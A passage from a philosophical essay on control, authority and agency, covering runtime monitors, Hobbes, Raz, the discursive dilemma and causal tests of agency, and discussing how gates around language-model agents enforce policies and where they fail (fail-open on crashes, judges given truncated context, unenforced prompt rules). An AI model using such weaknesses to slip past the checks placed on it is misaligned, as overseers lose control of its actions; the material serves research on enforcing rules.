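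The method also assumes that the monitor can hide an action from the outside world until it releases the action. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the answer, and then suppress the email. Similarly, a railway signal cannot hold a train back while making its driver believe that it has gone through. Basin and colleagues add that it remains unclear how an edit automaton would interact with a real system in general. Ramadge's *Some Tractable Supervisory Control Problems for Discrete-Event Systems Modeled by Büchi Automata* extends supervisory control to rules about what happens eventually by applying controllability to infinite strings.

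By definition, an edit automaton can block a program's actions and insert actions the program never attempted, so it could cause an audit as well as prevent one. But a fixed table determines what it does, giving a new state and at most one action to output for each state and attempted action. This looks like two-sided control by a mechanism with no aims of its own, unless the control belongs to whoever wrote the table.

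### What the guarantees assume

All these results assume that the monitor checks every relevant step and that the program cannot alter the monitor. Schneider states both assumptions explicitly. The guarantee is therefore a property of the whole arrangement of monitor, program and connections, not of the monitor alone.

The formal events must also match what people mean by the rule. Schneider's simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. The monitor is easy to diagram, but Schneider notes that the definition of "send" has to cover every way the program can send a message, and there may be many, some of them deep in the system. Similarly, a software gate cannot fully enforce a rule about deleting files if its list leaves out one of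 the commands that delete them.

### Rules around a language model

Engineers now build such mechanisms around large language models, which are programs trained mainly to predict text. A model by itself only produces text. To turn it into what they call an agent, a system that carries out tasks, engineers connect it to a second program called a runtime. The runtime sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. If the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the runtime carries out the request and sends back the result. This process repeats until it meets a stopping condition or reaches the limit on attempts.

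*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names the boundary between the two programs after Descartes's division of mind and body, but disclaims any metaphysical point. Permissions, stopping rules, retry limits and the format of the system's memory are often on the runtime's side. The model receives information about them only if the runtime writes it into the text. A system can therefore comply with a rule that the model has never received, just as a signaller who does not know about the locking still cannot set conflicting routes.

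The paper calls control exogenous when functions such as goal setting, permissions and stopping lie outside the learned model, and endogenous when the model has learned to carry them out itself. It describes three designs along this range. In "bounded services", the model plans or advises, and people keep the power to act. "Cartesian agents", the common design today, combine a learned model with an engineered runtime. "Integrated agents" learn most of the control themselves. Exogenous control gives developers places to log what the system does, restrict its tools and run checks, all of which they can change without retraining the model.

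It also has drawbacks. Small changes to the wording of a prompt or the format of a tool can alter the system's behaviour even when the task stays the same, which the paper calls wrapper sensitivity. A poor runtime can also hide what a model is capable of, so that a minor repair produces a sudden jump in apparent ability. A third drawback is the "symbol bottleneck", which arises because everything that passes between model and runtime must be text or structured commands, and anything the designers did not think to express that way is lost. Finally, a model trained on records of what people did may be poor at predicting the effects of its own actions. The paper argues for these drawbacks mainly from earlier research and a comparison with brains, and it does not measure how large they are.

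Developers of such systems often write a rule into the model's instructions without any mechanism to enforce it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls these instructions "Pretty Please" prompts and warns against confusing a description of the desired behaviour with adequate enforcement. In supervisory control terms, such a prompt may change which events the plant is likely to produce, but it doesn't disable any of them.

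### How well the gates work

Several groups have measured the difference on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A language model handles a customer's request under a written company policy and can change a database of bookings or orders. In the airline tasks, the booking tools will often carry out a change that the policy forbids, so either the model must follow the policy or something else must enforce it.

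Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, placed four simple gates in front of the airline tools. Each gate checks a proposed change against the current database and either allows it or rejects it with a reason. With GPT-4o mini, a small older model, the gates raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs showed almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test. A veto can help a system complete tasks because a forbidden change to a booking often makes the final result wrong as well as breaking the policy.

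The gates varied widely in quality. The one that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation blocked 161 changes, none of which belonged to the correct solution. The one for baggage allowances blocked 42 changes, of which 40 did belong to it. Both gates blocked changes equally reliably, but the baggage gate enforced the wrong rule. Even a correct block did not always lead to a completed task. In one task, the model's changes were repeatedly rejected, and it failed all five attempts because it never found an acceptable alternative. Reddy and colleagues therefore claim to guarantee only that the action is blocked, not that the task succeeds. Even that guarantee has an exception, because they built the gates to let a change through if the gate's own code crashed.

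Writing gates by hand takes work, so Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to translate the written policy into rules. An ordinary program then checked the rules, and a gate that doesn't use a language model enforced them. The share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a set of retail tasks. The total number of changes in the airline tasks also fell, from 353 to 116, so the system became more compliant partly by doing less. But it completed at least as many airline tasks as before, which suggests that most of the missing changes weren't needed.

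The translation step produced a real case of blocking. The policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, and the language model turned this into a rule that barred every tool until authentication, including the two that perform it, so no conversation could have started. A person would see at once that the policy can't mean that. The gate would have enforced the rule as written, but the separate check caught the mistake. That check repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for similar faults.

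*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found no such benefit from a different kind of gate on the same benchmark. Without gates, the agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations. Adding gates in which a second language model judged each proposed change did not reduce that rate by a statistically significant amount. Some versions had no real veto, since one only recorded the objection and another had the agent try again but let the last attempt through regardless. The strictest version did block changes, including some it should have allowed.

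Im traced two of these errors to missing information. To save space, the gate gave the judging model only a shortened record of the conversation. The record left out the status of an order in one case and the customer's authentication in the other, so the judge rejected legitimate requests for lack of evidence. Im did not measure how many of the failures had this cause. But the two cases fit the theory well, since a supervisor's decision depends on the string of past events, and the judge received only part of that string.

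These three evaluations do not compare the gates under the same conditions, and they cover only simple customer-service work. Still, they support using gates that apply an explicit rule to the actual state of the database, at least where a company can state its policy that precisely. A rule such as "do not flatter the customer" has no obvious test of this kind. For such rules, *From Alignment to Access Control* accepts enforcement that works only with some probability.

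The boundary between model and runtime is also moving. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will shift into the model as developers train whole agents on the results of their actions. Choosing tools, deciding to stop and recovering from errors then become learned habits. A permission check in front of a tool still works after such training, because it does not depend on why the model made the request. No separate mechanism guarantees a learned habit of stopping, whether or not that habit amounts to a commitment, which would also shape the model's further reasoning.

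## Authority and sovereignty in political and legal thought

Political and legal philosophers have mostly studied authority, which binds people even when they are physically able to disobey. A gate can stop a program from making a forbidden change, but it lacks this kind of authority because nobody has a duty to obey it. These philosophers usually use "sovereignty" to mean the highest authority in a state, which may lack final control over what happens there. For example, a government may issue binding laws against smuggling but be unable to stop it.

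In 1651, Thomas Hobbes considered whether something that cannot act could have authority, using the example of a bridge.

### Authors, actors and a bridge

In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes treats being a person as a kind of role. People act in their own person when their words and actions count as their own. They can also represent another man or thing, "whether truly or by fiction". Hobbes calls the representative the actor, and whoever owns the actor's words the author. Authority is the right to act that the author gives the actor. If a steward sells a landowner's field, the sale binds the landowner if he authorized it, but binds the steward if he only pretended to have that authority.

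In *Part I* of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that almost anything can have a representative. A rector can represent a church, a master a hospital and an overseer a bridge. The overseer can order stone for repairs in the bridge's name, but a bridge cannot be an author, so the overseer's authority has to come from the people who own or govern the bridge. Hobbes concludes that nobody can represent inanimate things until there is a civil government. A railway could likewise appoint an overseer for a lever frame, and the frame would then have a representative without being the source of any instruction.

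A crowd of people, like the bridge, is not yet a single thing that can act. For Hobbes, it becomes one person when one man or one assembly represents everybody in it, and that representative is the sovereign. The introduction to *Leviathan* describes the state as an artificial animal and sovereignty as the artificial soul that gives the whole body life and motion. Unlike a bridge, the people in the crowd can authorise their representative, and Hobbes holds that each of them is an author of everything the sovereign does.

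His sovereign is therefore an agent with other agents behind it. But Hobbes noticed that an assembly with an even number of members may divide equally. Since the voice of the majority counts as the voice of the whole, the assembly can then neither speak nor act.

### Commands and rules

John Austin's *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832) defines a sovereign as a determinate person or group that the bulk of a society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else. Laws are the sovereign's commands, and a command is a wish backed by a threat of harm. A group is determinate if we can say exactly who belongs to it. Austin requires this because he thinks an indeterminate group cannot command anything, so his sovereign has to be something that acts.

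H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), argues that habits of obedience cannot explain supreme legal power. Suppose people have obeyed King Rex for years, then he dies and his son takes the throne. Nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying the son, but the son's first order is already law because people accept a rule of succession. Laws also outlive the people who made them, and Hart gives the example of a woman convicted in England in 1944 under the Witchcraft Act of 1735.

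Constitutions that limit the legislature are harder for Austin to explain. No official body is then free of legal limits, so Austin looked for the sovereign among the electors. Hart objects that most of society would then be habitually obeying itself. A defender of Austin can reply that people give orders as electors and obey them as private individuals. But only rules can determine who is an elector and what counts as a vote, so the supreme body exists because of rules that it did not command.

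Hart replaces the commander with a "rule of recognition", which officials follow in deciding what counts as law, such as the rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. His account still requires agents, because the rule exists only while officials treat it as a standard for their own conduct, an attitude that Hart calls the internal point of view. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, would add that someone must still decide cases that the rules do not cover.

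Hart also used authority to distinguish a legal system from a gunman who makes people hand over their money. *A Few Words on Authority* argues that this created a dilemma for his theory. If officials accept the rules only out of fear or social pressure, Hart has not distinguished law from the gunman. If they need moral reasons to accept the rules, he cannot keep law as separate from morality as he intended. Joseph Raz, who also wanted to keep law and morality apart, began by asking what anything must be like to have authority.

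### Raz's argument

Raz's "Authority, Law, and Morality" (1985) can be set out in six steps:

1. Every legal system claims legitimate authority over its subjects.
2. Something that by its nature claims legitimate authority must be capable of having it, even if the claim is false.
3. An authority does its work by standing between people and the reasons that already apply to them.
4. A directive can do this only if it is someone's view of how its subjects should behave, or if someone at least presents it as such.
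5. People must also be able to tell what the directive requires without going back to the reasons it was meant to settle.
6. So law must consist of directives that meet both of these conditions.

For the first step, Bix (2023) quotes Raz's evidence that legal institutions are officially called "authorities", regard themselves as entitled to impose obligations, and hold that people owe them allegiance and ought to obey. The next step is that a legal system may lack legitimate authority because it is unjust, but not because, like a stone, it is the kind of thing that cannot have authority. Raz thinks that officials everywhere could not misunderstand the idea of authority so badly as to claim it for something that could not have it.

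The third step comes from what Raz calls the service conception of authority. Himma (2007) explains in *Just Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do* that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects, and its decision then replaces those reasons in their thinking. *Joseph Raz* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives the example of two farmers who own a plot of land together and cannot agree on how to divide it fairly. They ask an arbitrator, who tells them to divide it fairly. This is useless because they still have to settle what is fair. If the arbitrator instead awards two thirds to one of them, they can act on the decision without reopening the argument.

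The farmers need a judgment to replace their own. A river might end their quarrel by changing course and cutting the plot in two, but that would not be a judgment. The judgment need not belong to one person, and the post allows that a group's view may not simply reduce to its members' views.

Kenneth Himma draws the line more narrowly. In *The Nature of Authority* (2024), he holds that only beings who are self-aware, able to communicate and rationally competent can have authority or be subject to it. Suppose someone implants a microchip in your brain and moves your body by speaking orders to it. That person controls your movements completely but is not exercising authority, because the chip bypasses your thinking. An authority has to give people something they would regard as a reason to comply, and Himma thinks only the threat of a penalty can reliably do this. Since a robber can threaten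 people too, he adds in *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right* (2026) that an authority must have a plausible claim to be entitled to issue its orders.

### Testing the argument on a lever frame and on custom

A signaller can find out what a lever frame permits by trying the levers, without thinking about collisions. In that respect the frame resembles a clear directive. But any authority belongs to the engineers who cut the notches or to the railway, because the engineers had a view of how the signaller should behave and the frame has none.

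This lets us separate authority from control. Suppose a fitter removes a tappet while the rule book still forbids conflicting routes. The railway keeps its authority but loses control, because the signaller can now pull the lever, though doing so would be wrong. If the railway instead removes one of the tracks and withdraws the rule without altering the frame, the signaller is allowed to pull the lever, but the frame still stops it from moving.

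The driver of an approaching train is a harder case for Raz. Drivers have a duty to stop at a red signal, and the locking may be the only reason this signal is red. The frame then helps determine what the driver ought to do, although nobody has formed a view about this particular train. Raz can answer that the people who wrote the rule book held the general view that drivers should stop at red signals, and that the frame only supplies the fact to which their rule applies. In the same way, a thunderstorm supplies the fact to which a rule about closing an outdoor swimming pool applies.

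Nobody issues custom, but Raz answers that a custom can hardly fail to reflect what most of the population thinks people should do. This works better for a village where everybody believes that neighbours may cross each other's fields than for a practice that grew out of habit, where each person only does what the others already do. International law often changes without any institution that has the power to change it, and Haque examines three ways this happens in *The Inner Logic of International Law*. A follower of Raz must either find a shared view in what states do or deny that the new law has authority.

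Leiter (2010), in *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View*, considers a legal system whose officials agree that moral principles can count as law. His student Lisa Christensen Gee pointed out that this is certainly someone's view, namely the officials' view of how to decide what is law. Leiter accepts the point but replies that a particular norm may become valid in this way without expressing anyone's view of what people should do.

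Raz argues that an authority has not directed everything that follows from its directives. Suppose a mathematician proves that the truth of Goldbach's hypothesis depends on the solution to a certain equation. If someone else solves the equation fifty years later, and the solution shows that the hypothesis is true, the first mathematician still has not proved it. The paper *Joseph Raz* objects that judges seem to add such consequences to the law whenever they interpret it. A ban on "cruel and unusual punishment", for example, gives people little guidance until judges interpret it.

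Ronald Dworkin attacked the argument's starting point. He objected that law is not a person, so it cannot literally claim anything, and that not all officials make the claim on its behalf. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, for example, did not believe that law could create moral obligations. Gardner (2012), in *How Law Claims, What Law Claims*, replies that law makes its claims through officials who speak for it. He adds that people can claim what they do not believe, and that Holmes used the ordinary language of rights and obligations when he sat as a judge.

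Gardner still denies that a legal system forms intentions of its own. He counts companies, legislatures, orchestras and football teams as agents because their members act with the aim that the whole should do something no member does alone, as when legislators vote so that the legislature will legislate. A legal system regulates almost every part of life, but nobody intends that overall result, which comes about as market outcomes do. If Gardner is right, Raz's condition requires agents who issue the directives and speak for the law, but the legal system need not be a further agent, just as Hobbes's bridge need not be an agent to have an overseer.

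### When a majority contradicts itself

Hobbes took the majority's voice as the voice of the whole, but a group that does this on several connected questions can contradict itself. Suppose three voters consider two propositions, p and q, and also whether both are true:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

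A majority can accept p, accept q, and reject "p and q" even when every voter is consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma, after an older puzzle about courts. In that puzzle, three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. The defendant is liable if the judges vote on each condition separately, but goes free if they vote directly on liability.

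The conflict is more extreme in another of their examples. Three employees will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee believes that a different condition is not met. For each condition, a majority therefore believes that it is met, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice.

List and Pettit prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They assume that every voter's judgments are complete (for each proposition, the voter accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the voter accepts whatever follows from the rest). No procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments have the same three properties while also meeting these conditions:

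- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of such voters.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the voters' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The table contains most of the proof. In it, p, q and "not both" each have exactly two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure commits it to "p and q", which contradicts "not both". If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "p and q", which entails p, but the group has not accepted p.

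For a larger odd group, we can add voters in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of p, q and "not both", so the three still have equal support. In an even group, half the voters can accept "p and q" and half can reject it. The group must then accept both "p and q" and its negation, or neither.

### An electorate with the last word

Suppose a constitution lets voters settle public spending by referendum, and no court or parliament can override the results. In January they vote to cut taxes, in June to raise defence spending, and in September not to cut other spending. If the state cannot borrow, these decisions may conflict even though each voter had a workable plan. List and Pettit describe a political party in much the same position.

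The electorate has two-sided control over each question taken separately, because it can pass or reject the measure. No single voter has this control, because the other two can outvote any one voter. The control belongs to the voters together. But they have no coherent plan, and it is hard to regard their three decisions as the choice of one agent. This seems to be a case of final control that no agent has.

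A critic can object that the control is not final, because nobody can carry out all three decisions, and the treasury official who has to choose which one gives way controls the budget. But the constitution could settle the matter by a rule, for instance that the oldest conflicting vote lapses. The tax cut would then lapse without anyone deciding against it. Whoever sets the order of the referendums gains influence under this rule, unless that person draws the order by lot.

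Many individuals also want lower taxes, more defence spending and no cuts, and we still call them agents. But a person who notices the conflict has a reason to give something up. In the table, each voter's opinions are already consistent, so the contradiction in the totals gives no voter a reason to reconsider.

The theorem alone does not settle whether the electorate is an agent. It shows that the electorate's judgments can contradict each other, not that they will, and it does not apply to a single isolated question. To conclude that the electorate is not an agent, we also have to assume that an agent must keep its judgments roughly consistent. Even then, the example supports only the claim that a whole can have control without being an agent. It does not support the claim that control can exist with no agents anywhere, because the electorate consists of people who act when they vote.

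### Can better procedures make an agent?

A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the conditions. If an odd number of voters can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents, majority voting avoids the contradiction. The result always matches the views of the voter in the middle. A group can also let one person decide, which gives up anonymity.

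Requiring a larger majority also works, but it leaves questions open. With three questions, the group would accept only what more than two thirds of its members accept. If p, q and "not both" each passed that test, fewer than a third of the members would have rejected each one, so at least one member would have accepted all three, which no consistent voter does. In the table, nothing passes, so the group has no view on any of the three questions. List and Pettit note that a group needing this much agreement would often be unable to get anything done.

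The most practical method is to vote on some questions and derive the other answers from the results. The court votes on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, then derives the verdict. Under this method, the employees would have to accept a sacrifice that every one of them opposes. In their later book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group organised to keep its attitudes coherent can be an agent in its own right. The employees' case gives this some support, because the group reaches a conclusion that no member holds.

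It also shows why coherence is not enough for agency. A simple program could derive the third answer from the other two, much as setting some levers in a railway lever frame locks others. The frame prevents conflicting signals, but it has no opinions about trains. A group of people has more than coherence if its members notice a conflict, argue about it and change the group's earlier decisions. They also have to choose which questions to vote on directly, a choice that logic does not determine.

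### Do legislatures have intentions?

Lawyers face this problem whenever a court asks what a parliament intended. Jeremy Waldron's doubts about legislative intent date back to *Legislators' Intentions and Unintentional Legislation* (1995). According to a review of Richard Ekins's book *The Nature of Legislative Intent* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Waldron defends a "voting machine" model, in which a statute is the output of a process and not the choice of an agent.

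The employees' votes suggest how that could happen. Suppose three legislators vote separately on three clauses, and each clause passes two to one with a different member opposed. The statute contains all three clauses, although no member wanted all of them.

Ekins argues that a legislature is itself an agent, which forms intentions and responds to reasons. The intention behind a statute is the plan set out in the bill, which we can expect to be coherent "as if chosen by a sole legislator" (quoted in The New Rambler's *The Best of All Possible Congresses*). This intention is not the majority's alone, since members who vote against the bill still share what Ekins calls a standing intention, a general plan to choose particular plans together. Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* warns that this may not satisfy everyone, because the members' unanimity can rest on the legislature's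 authority over them and not on their voluntary assent. Authority would then help explain how the legislature becomes an agent, whereas Raz starts with someone's view and asks how it could have authority.

Waldron's defender can say that "as if chosen" admits that nobody chose. The strength of this reply depends largely on the procedure. If the three legislators also hold a final vote on the whole bill, they may pass it as a compromise, and people who accept a compromise share a plan, even if it was nobody's first choice. If they vote only clause by clause and a clerk assembles the text, the voting machine is the better description.

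Critics of that model think it makes statutes unintelligible. *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* compares a law with no intention behind it to the pattern of bones in a shaman's ritual, arguing that words have meaning only through someone's intention to communicate. This seems too strong for the three clauses, since the members who voted for each clause understood it. The objection is stronger where nobody considered the question before the court, which the review site Jotwell calls the "no mind" problem. Stephanie Collins and David Tan replied in 2024 that a parliament's procedures can give it a rational point of view of its own. *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* interprets them as saying that parliaments are group agents whose intentions determine what statutes say and cannot be reduced to their members' intentions.

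### Agents without sovereignty

Agency can also exist without sovereignty, and Hannah Arendt thought that for human beings it always does. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she describes sovereignty as complete self-sufficiency and mastery. She argues that nobody can have this, because everyone lives among other people who also act, and that no one could be free if freedom required it.

Sharon Krause's *Agency* (2017) develops this into a theory of "non-sovereign agency". She objects to the common view that agency consists of intentional choice and control over one's own action. She argues that agency requires both initiative and an effect on the world, and that the effect often depends on how others respond. For example, a lecturer who steps up to the lectern begins the course only because the students recognise what is happening and go along with it.

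Krause also recalls a young black colleague who was late for his lift after a night of fundraising in a rich white suburb. When the manager told him he could at least run, he answered that people would think he had stolen a television. He could control how fast he moved, but Krause argues that arousing suspicion would have been part of what he did by running there.

Someone could object that this confuses an action with its results. The lecturer fully controls standing up to speak, and the students affect only what follows. Similarly, the signaller controls the pull on a locked lever but not whether the lever moves. Krause would not accept this narrow description, because we hold people accountable for more than they intend or control. Her examples include people who discriminate without meaning to. Even on the narrow description, the signaller is an agent who lacks final control over the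 routes.

Krause's concept of agency is narrower than that of the political theorist Jane Bennett, who finds agency in electrons, trees and the wind. For Krause, an agent must be able to respond to norms, meaning ideas of what ought to be. Hurricane Katrina caused great misery in New Orleans, but nobody holds it accountable. By this test, the signaller is an agent but the lever frame is not. It is less clear whether an electorate is an agent. Its members can respond to norms, but Krause describes collective agency as acting in concert, with a shared purpose and coordinated initiatives. People voting separately on separate questions may have neither.

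## Causal and behavioural tests of agency

Krause's criterion, the ability to respond to norms, is hard to apply to an electorate or a machine because people disagree about what counts as responding. Some AI researchers have looked for tests that need only an experiment or a record of behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule relating its inputs to its outputs, if its actions had different effects on the world.

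A firm sets its price to make a profit. If it learned that its customers had come to care more about price, it would probably charge a different amount. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. By this definition, the firm is an agent and the rock isn't, because only the firm would change what it does if its actions had different effects.

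### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues explain the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

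An experimenter can now change the ice or the cheese and give the mouse time to learn about the change:

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the third row, the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, so it has to set off left to reach cheese on the right. A mouse that always makes the better choice passes the test, while one that always turns right fails, even though both behave identically in the original set-up.

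The formal version uses two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record what happens on one occasion: which way the mouse chooses, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the other object-level variables. The mechanisms in this example are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the chance that the cheese is on the right. If changing one mechanism changes another while the others stay fixed, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. An arrow from the ice to the decision rule means that the mouse chooses differently when its choices have different effects. In an ordinary chain of causes, where X causes Y and Y causes Z, changing one mechanism doesn't change any other, so the method finds no agents.

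The change has to last for many trials, because the mouse can adapt only to what it has had a chance to notice. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese once and the mouse goes to the wrong side, the result is not evidence against the mouse's agency.

Two further experiments separate goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the ice, so its position is only a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affected anything, it would stop responding to the cheese as well. This second check excludes rules that change for some reason other than their effects. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method correctly identifies agents and their goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent always takes the option with the highest expected payoff, which real mice and firms do not always do.

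### Thermostats and trained policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heater on at 18, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. The switching rule has not adapted, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

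They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards, in the same way. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the policy will not generally adapt if the effects of its actions change. The training process would have produced a different policy if those effects had been different, so the training process is an agent. They think this shows that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them.

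The rewiring also makes the thermostat lose control of the temperature. A thermostat that checked each evening whether its heating had warmed the room, and reversed its switching if it had not, would regain control after the rewiring. It would also pass the causal test. So a system can have two-sided control in familiar conditions without being an agent in this sense, but something in the system must adapt if it is to keep that control when its actions start to have the opposite effect.

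### Testing the lever frame

We can apply the test to two levers that clear signals for conflicting routes:

1. **Choose the variables.** The object-level variables are the position of lever 2, whether lever 1 can move, and whether trains collide. The two mechanisms that matter are the locking, which makes lever 1 depend on lever 2, and the track layout, which determines whether clearing both signals can cause a collision.
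2. **Measure the locking.** With lever 2 normal, lever 1 moves. With lever 2 reversed, it does not.
3. **Change what the locking achieves.** The railway builds a bridge that carries one route over the other, so that both signals can safely be clear together.
4. **Allow time for adaptation.** Signallers work the levers every day for a year.
5. **Measure the locking again.** With lever 2 reversed, lever 1 still does not move.

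The layout has no causal effect on the locking, so the frame alone is not an agent. If the railway makes the opposite change and builds a crossing between two previously separate routes, the frame still lets the signaller clear both. A software gate with a fixed list also fails this test, since it will block a command to delete files even after someone has installed a backup that makes the deletion harmless.

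The frame and its engineers together pass the test. If the engineers hear about the bridge, they have a reason to remove the tappet, because a needless lock delays trains, so the locking now responds to the layout. To find out what the engineers want, we can imagine that collisions no longer affected whether an inspector approved the line. If the engineers still adapted the locking, preventing collisions would be one of their goals. If they stopped, they were only after approval, which was certainly one concern at Willesden in 1859. And if the notches no longer affected the levers, the engineers would have no reason to recut them.

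A frame passes the test only as long as somebody would revise its locking. It fails if it has outlived its designers and nobody would alter it. Yet a frame that passes and one that fails may be physically identical, and both block conflicting routes in the same way.

How quickly the system adapts also matters. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post that shares several authors with the 2022 paper, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person can respond to cold weather at once by putting on a coat, but a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur. The locking in a working signal box is fixed over a few minutes but adapts over several years.

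A system can also pass the test without having final control. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a human can override a learning system's decisions before they take effect. The system still counts as an agent, because its best decisions depend on how the overriding works and it adapts to that. By this test, final control is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency, since a locked frame has final control over a route but is not an agent.

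### Models that learn from their prompt

A large language model can pick up new information from its prompt, even though its numerical weights normally stay fixed during use, like those of a frozen policy. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues place language models among systems that learn from others, the highest of four levels of adaptation they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Suppose a model manages files with two tools, "archive" and "delete", and a note in its prompt says that a fault has swapped their effects. If the model calls "delete" to archive a file, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. If it ignores the note, it has failed to adapt, at least to this kind of change. A harder test would leave out the note, so the model would have to discover the swap from the results of its calls.

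Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because we can tell them in ordinary language that their actions have new consequences. If reading a note counts as adaptation for people, it should count for models too, unless the definition adds a condition about what goes on inside. The note is only a new input to the model's fixed weights, so its policy arguably has not changed, but a similar description would fit a person who reads the note. A model can adapt to some changes and not to others, so the answer has to come from experiments on particular models.

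*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method that first tests what an agent can do, then changes its environment in controlled ways and gives it tasks with several goals. The method also examines the model's internal representations. The changes to the environment are relevant to the causal test when they alter the effects of the agent's actions, but they measure ability if they only make the task harder.

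### Comparing two explanations of behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test that requires no intervention, only a record of what the system did. The test compares a "device" explanation, which describes how the system reacts to each input, with an "agent" explanation, in which the system has a particular goal and mostly takes the best available action towards it. The idea comes from Dennett, who holds that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it.

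Orseau and colleagues give each explanation a prior probability of one half, then apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × ½ ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) × ½ + P(behaviour | device) × ½]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the observed behaviour has probability 0.02 if the system is an agent and 0.0005 if it is a device. If an observer initially considers the two equally likely, the posterior probability of an agent is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.00025), or about 0.976. If the observer initially gives an agent a probability of 0.01, the same evidence raises it to about 0.29. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the prior and call the result a subjective probability.

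In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices they consider react only to the square in front and the last move, which still allows about 10^14 rules. Each agent heads for one of the balloons, with varying competence. When the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the device explanation fit much better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was more than 900 times as probable under the agent explanation. The agent explanation also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even a clumsy route was good evidence of a goal. When the triangle made a hundred random moves, the probability that it was a device was 0.92.

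Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the method. If a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between yes and no, the description of its behaviour is already too short for naming a goal to shorten it. The method also considers only what the system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues come close to conceding the first point when they describe the thermostat as "on the knife edge". The rule "heat when the room is below the set temperature" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The lever frame illustrates both objections. A list of the locks is as short as any statement of purpose when the frame has two levers, but with a hundred levers it is much longer than "never clear conflicting routes" plus a map of the tracks. The larger frame might count as an agent and the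 smaller one as a device, although both work in the same way. A defender can reply that we should keep watching after the railway builds a bridge, because locks that no longer prevent anything would be evidence against the supposed goal. That is true, but doing so amounts to running Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

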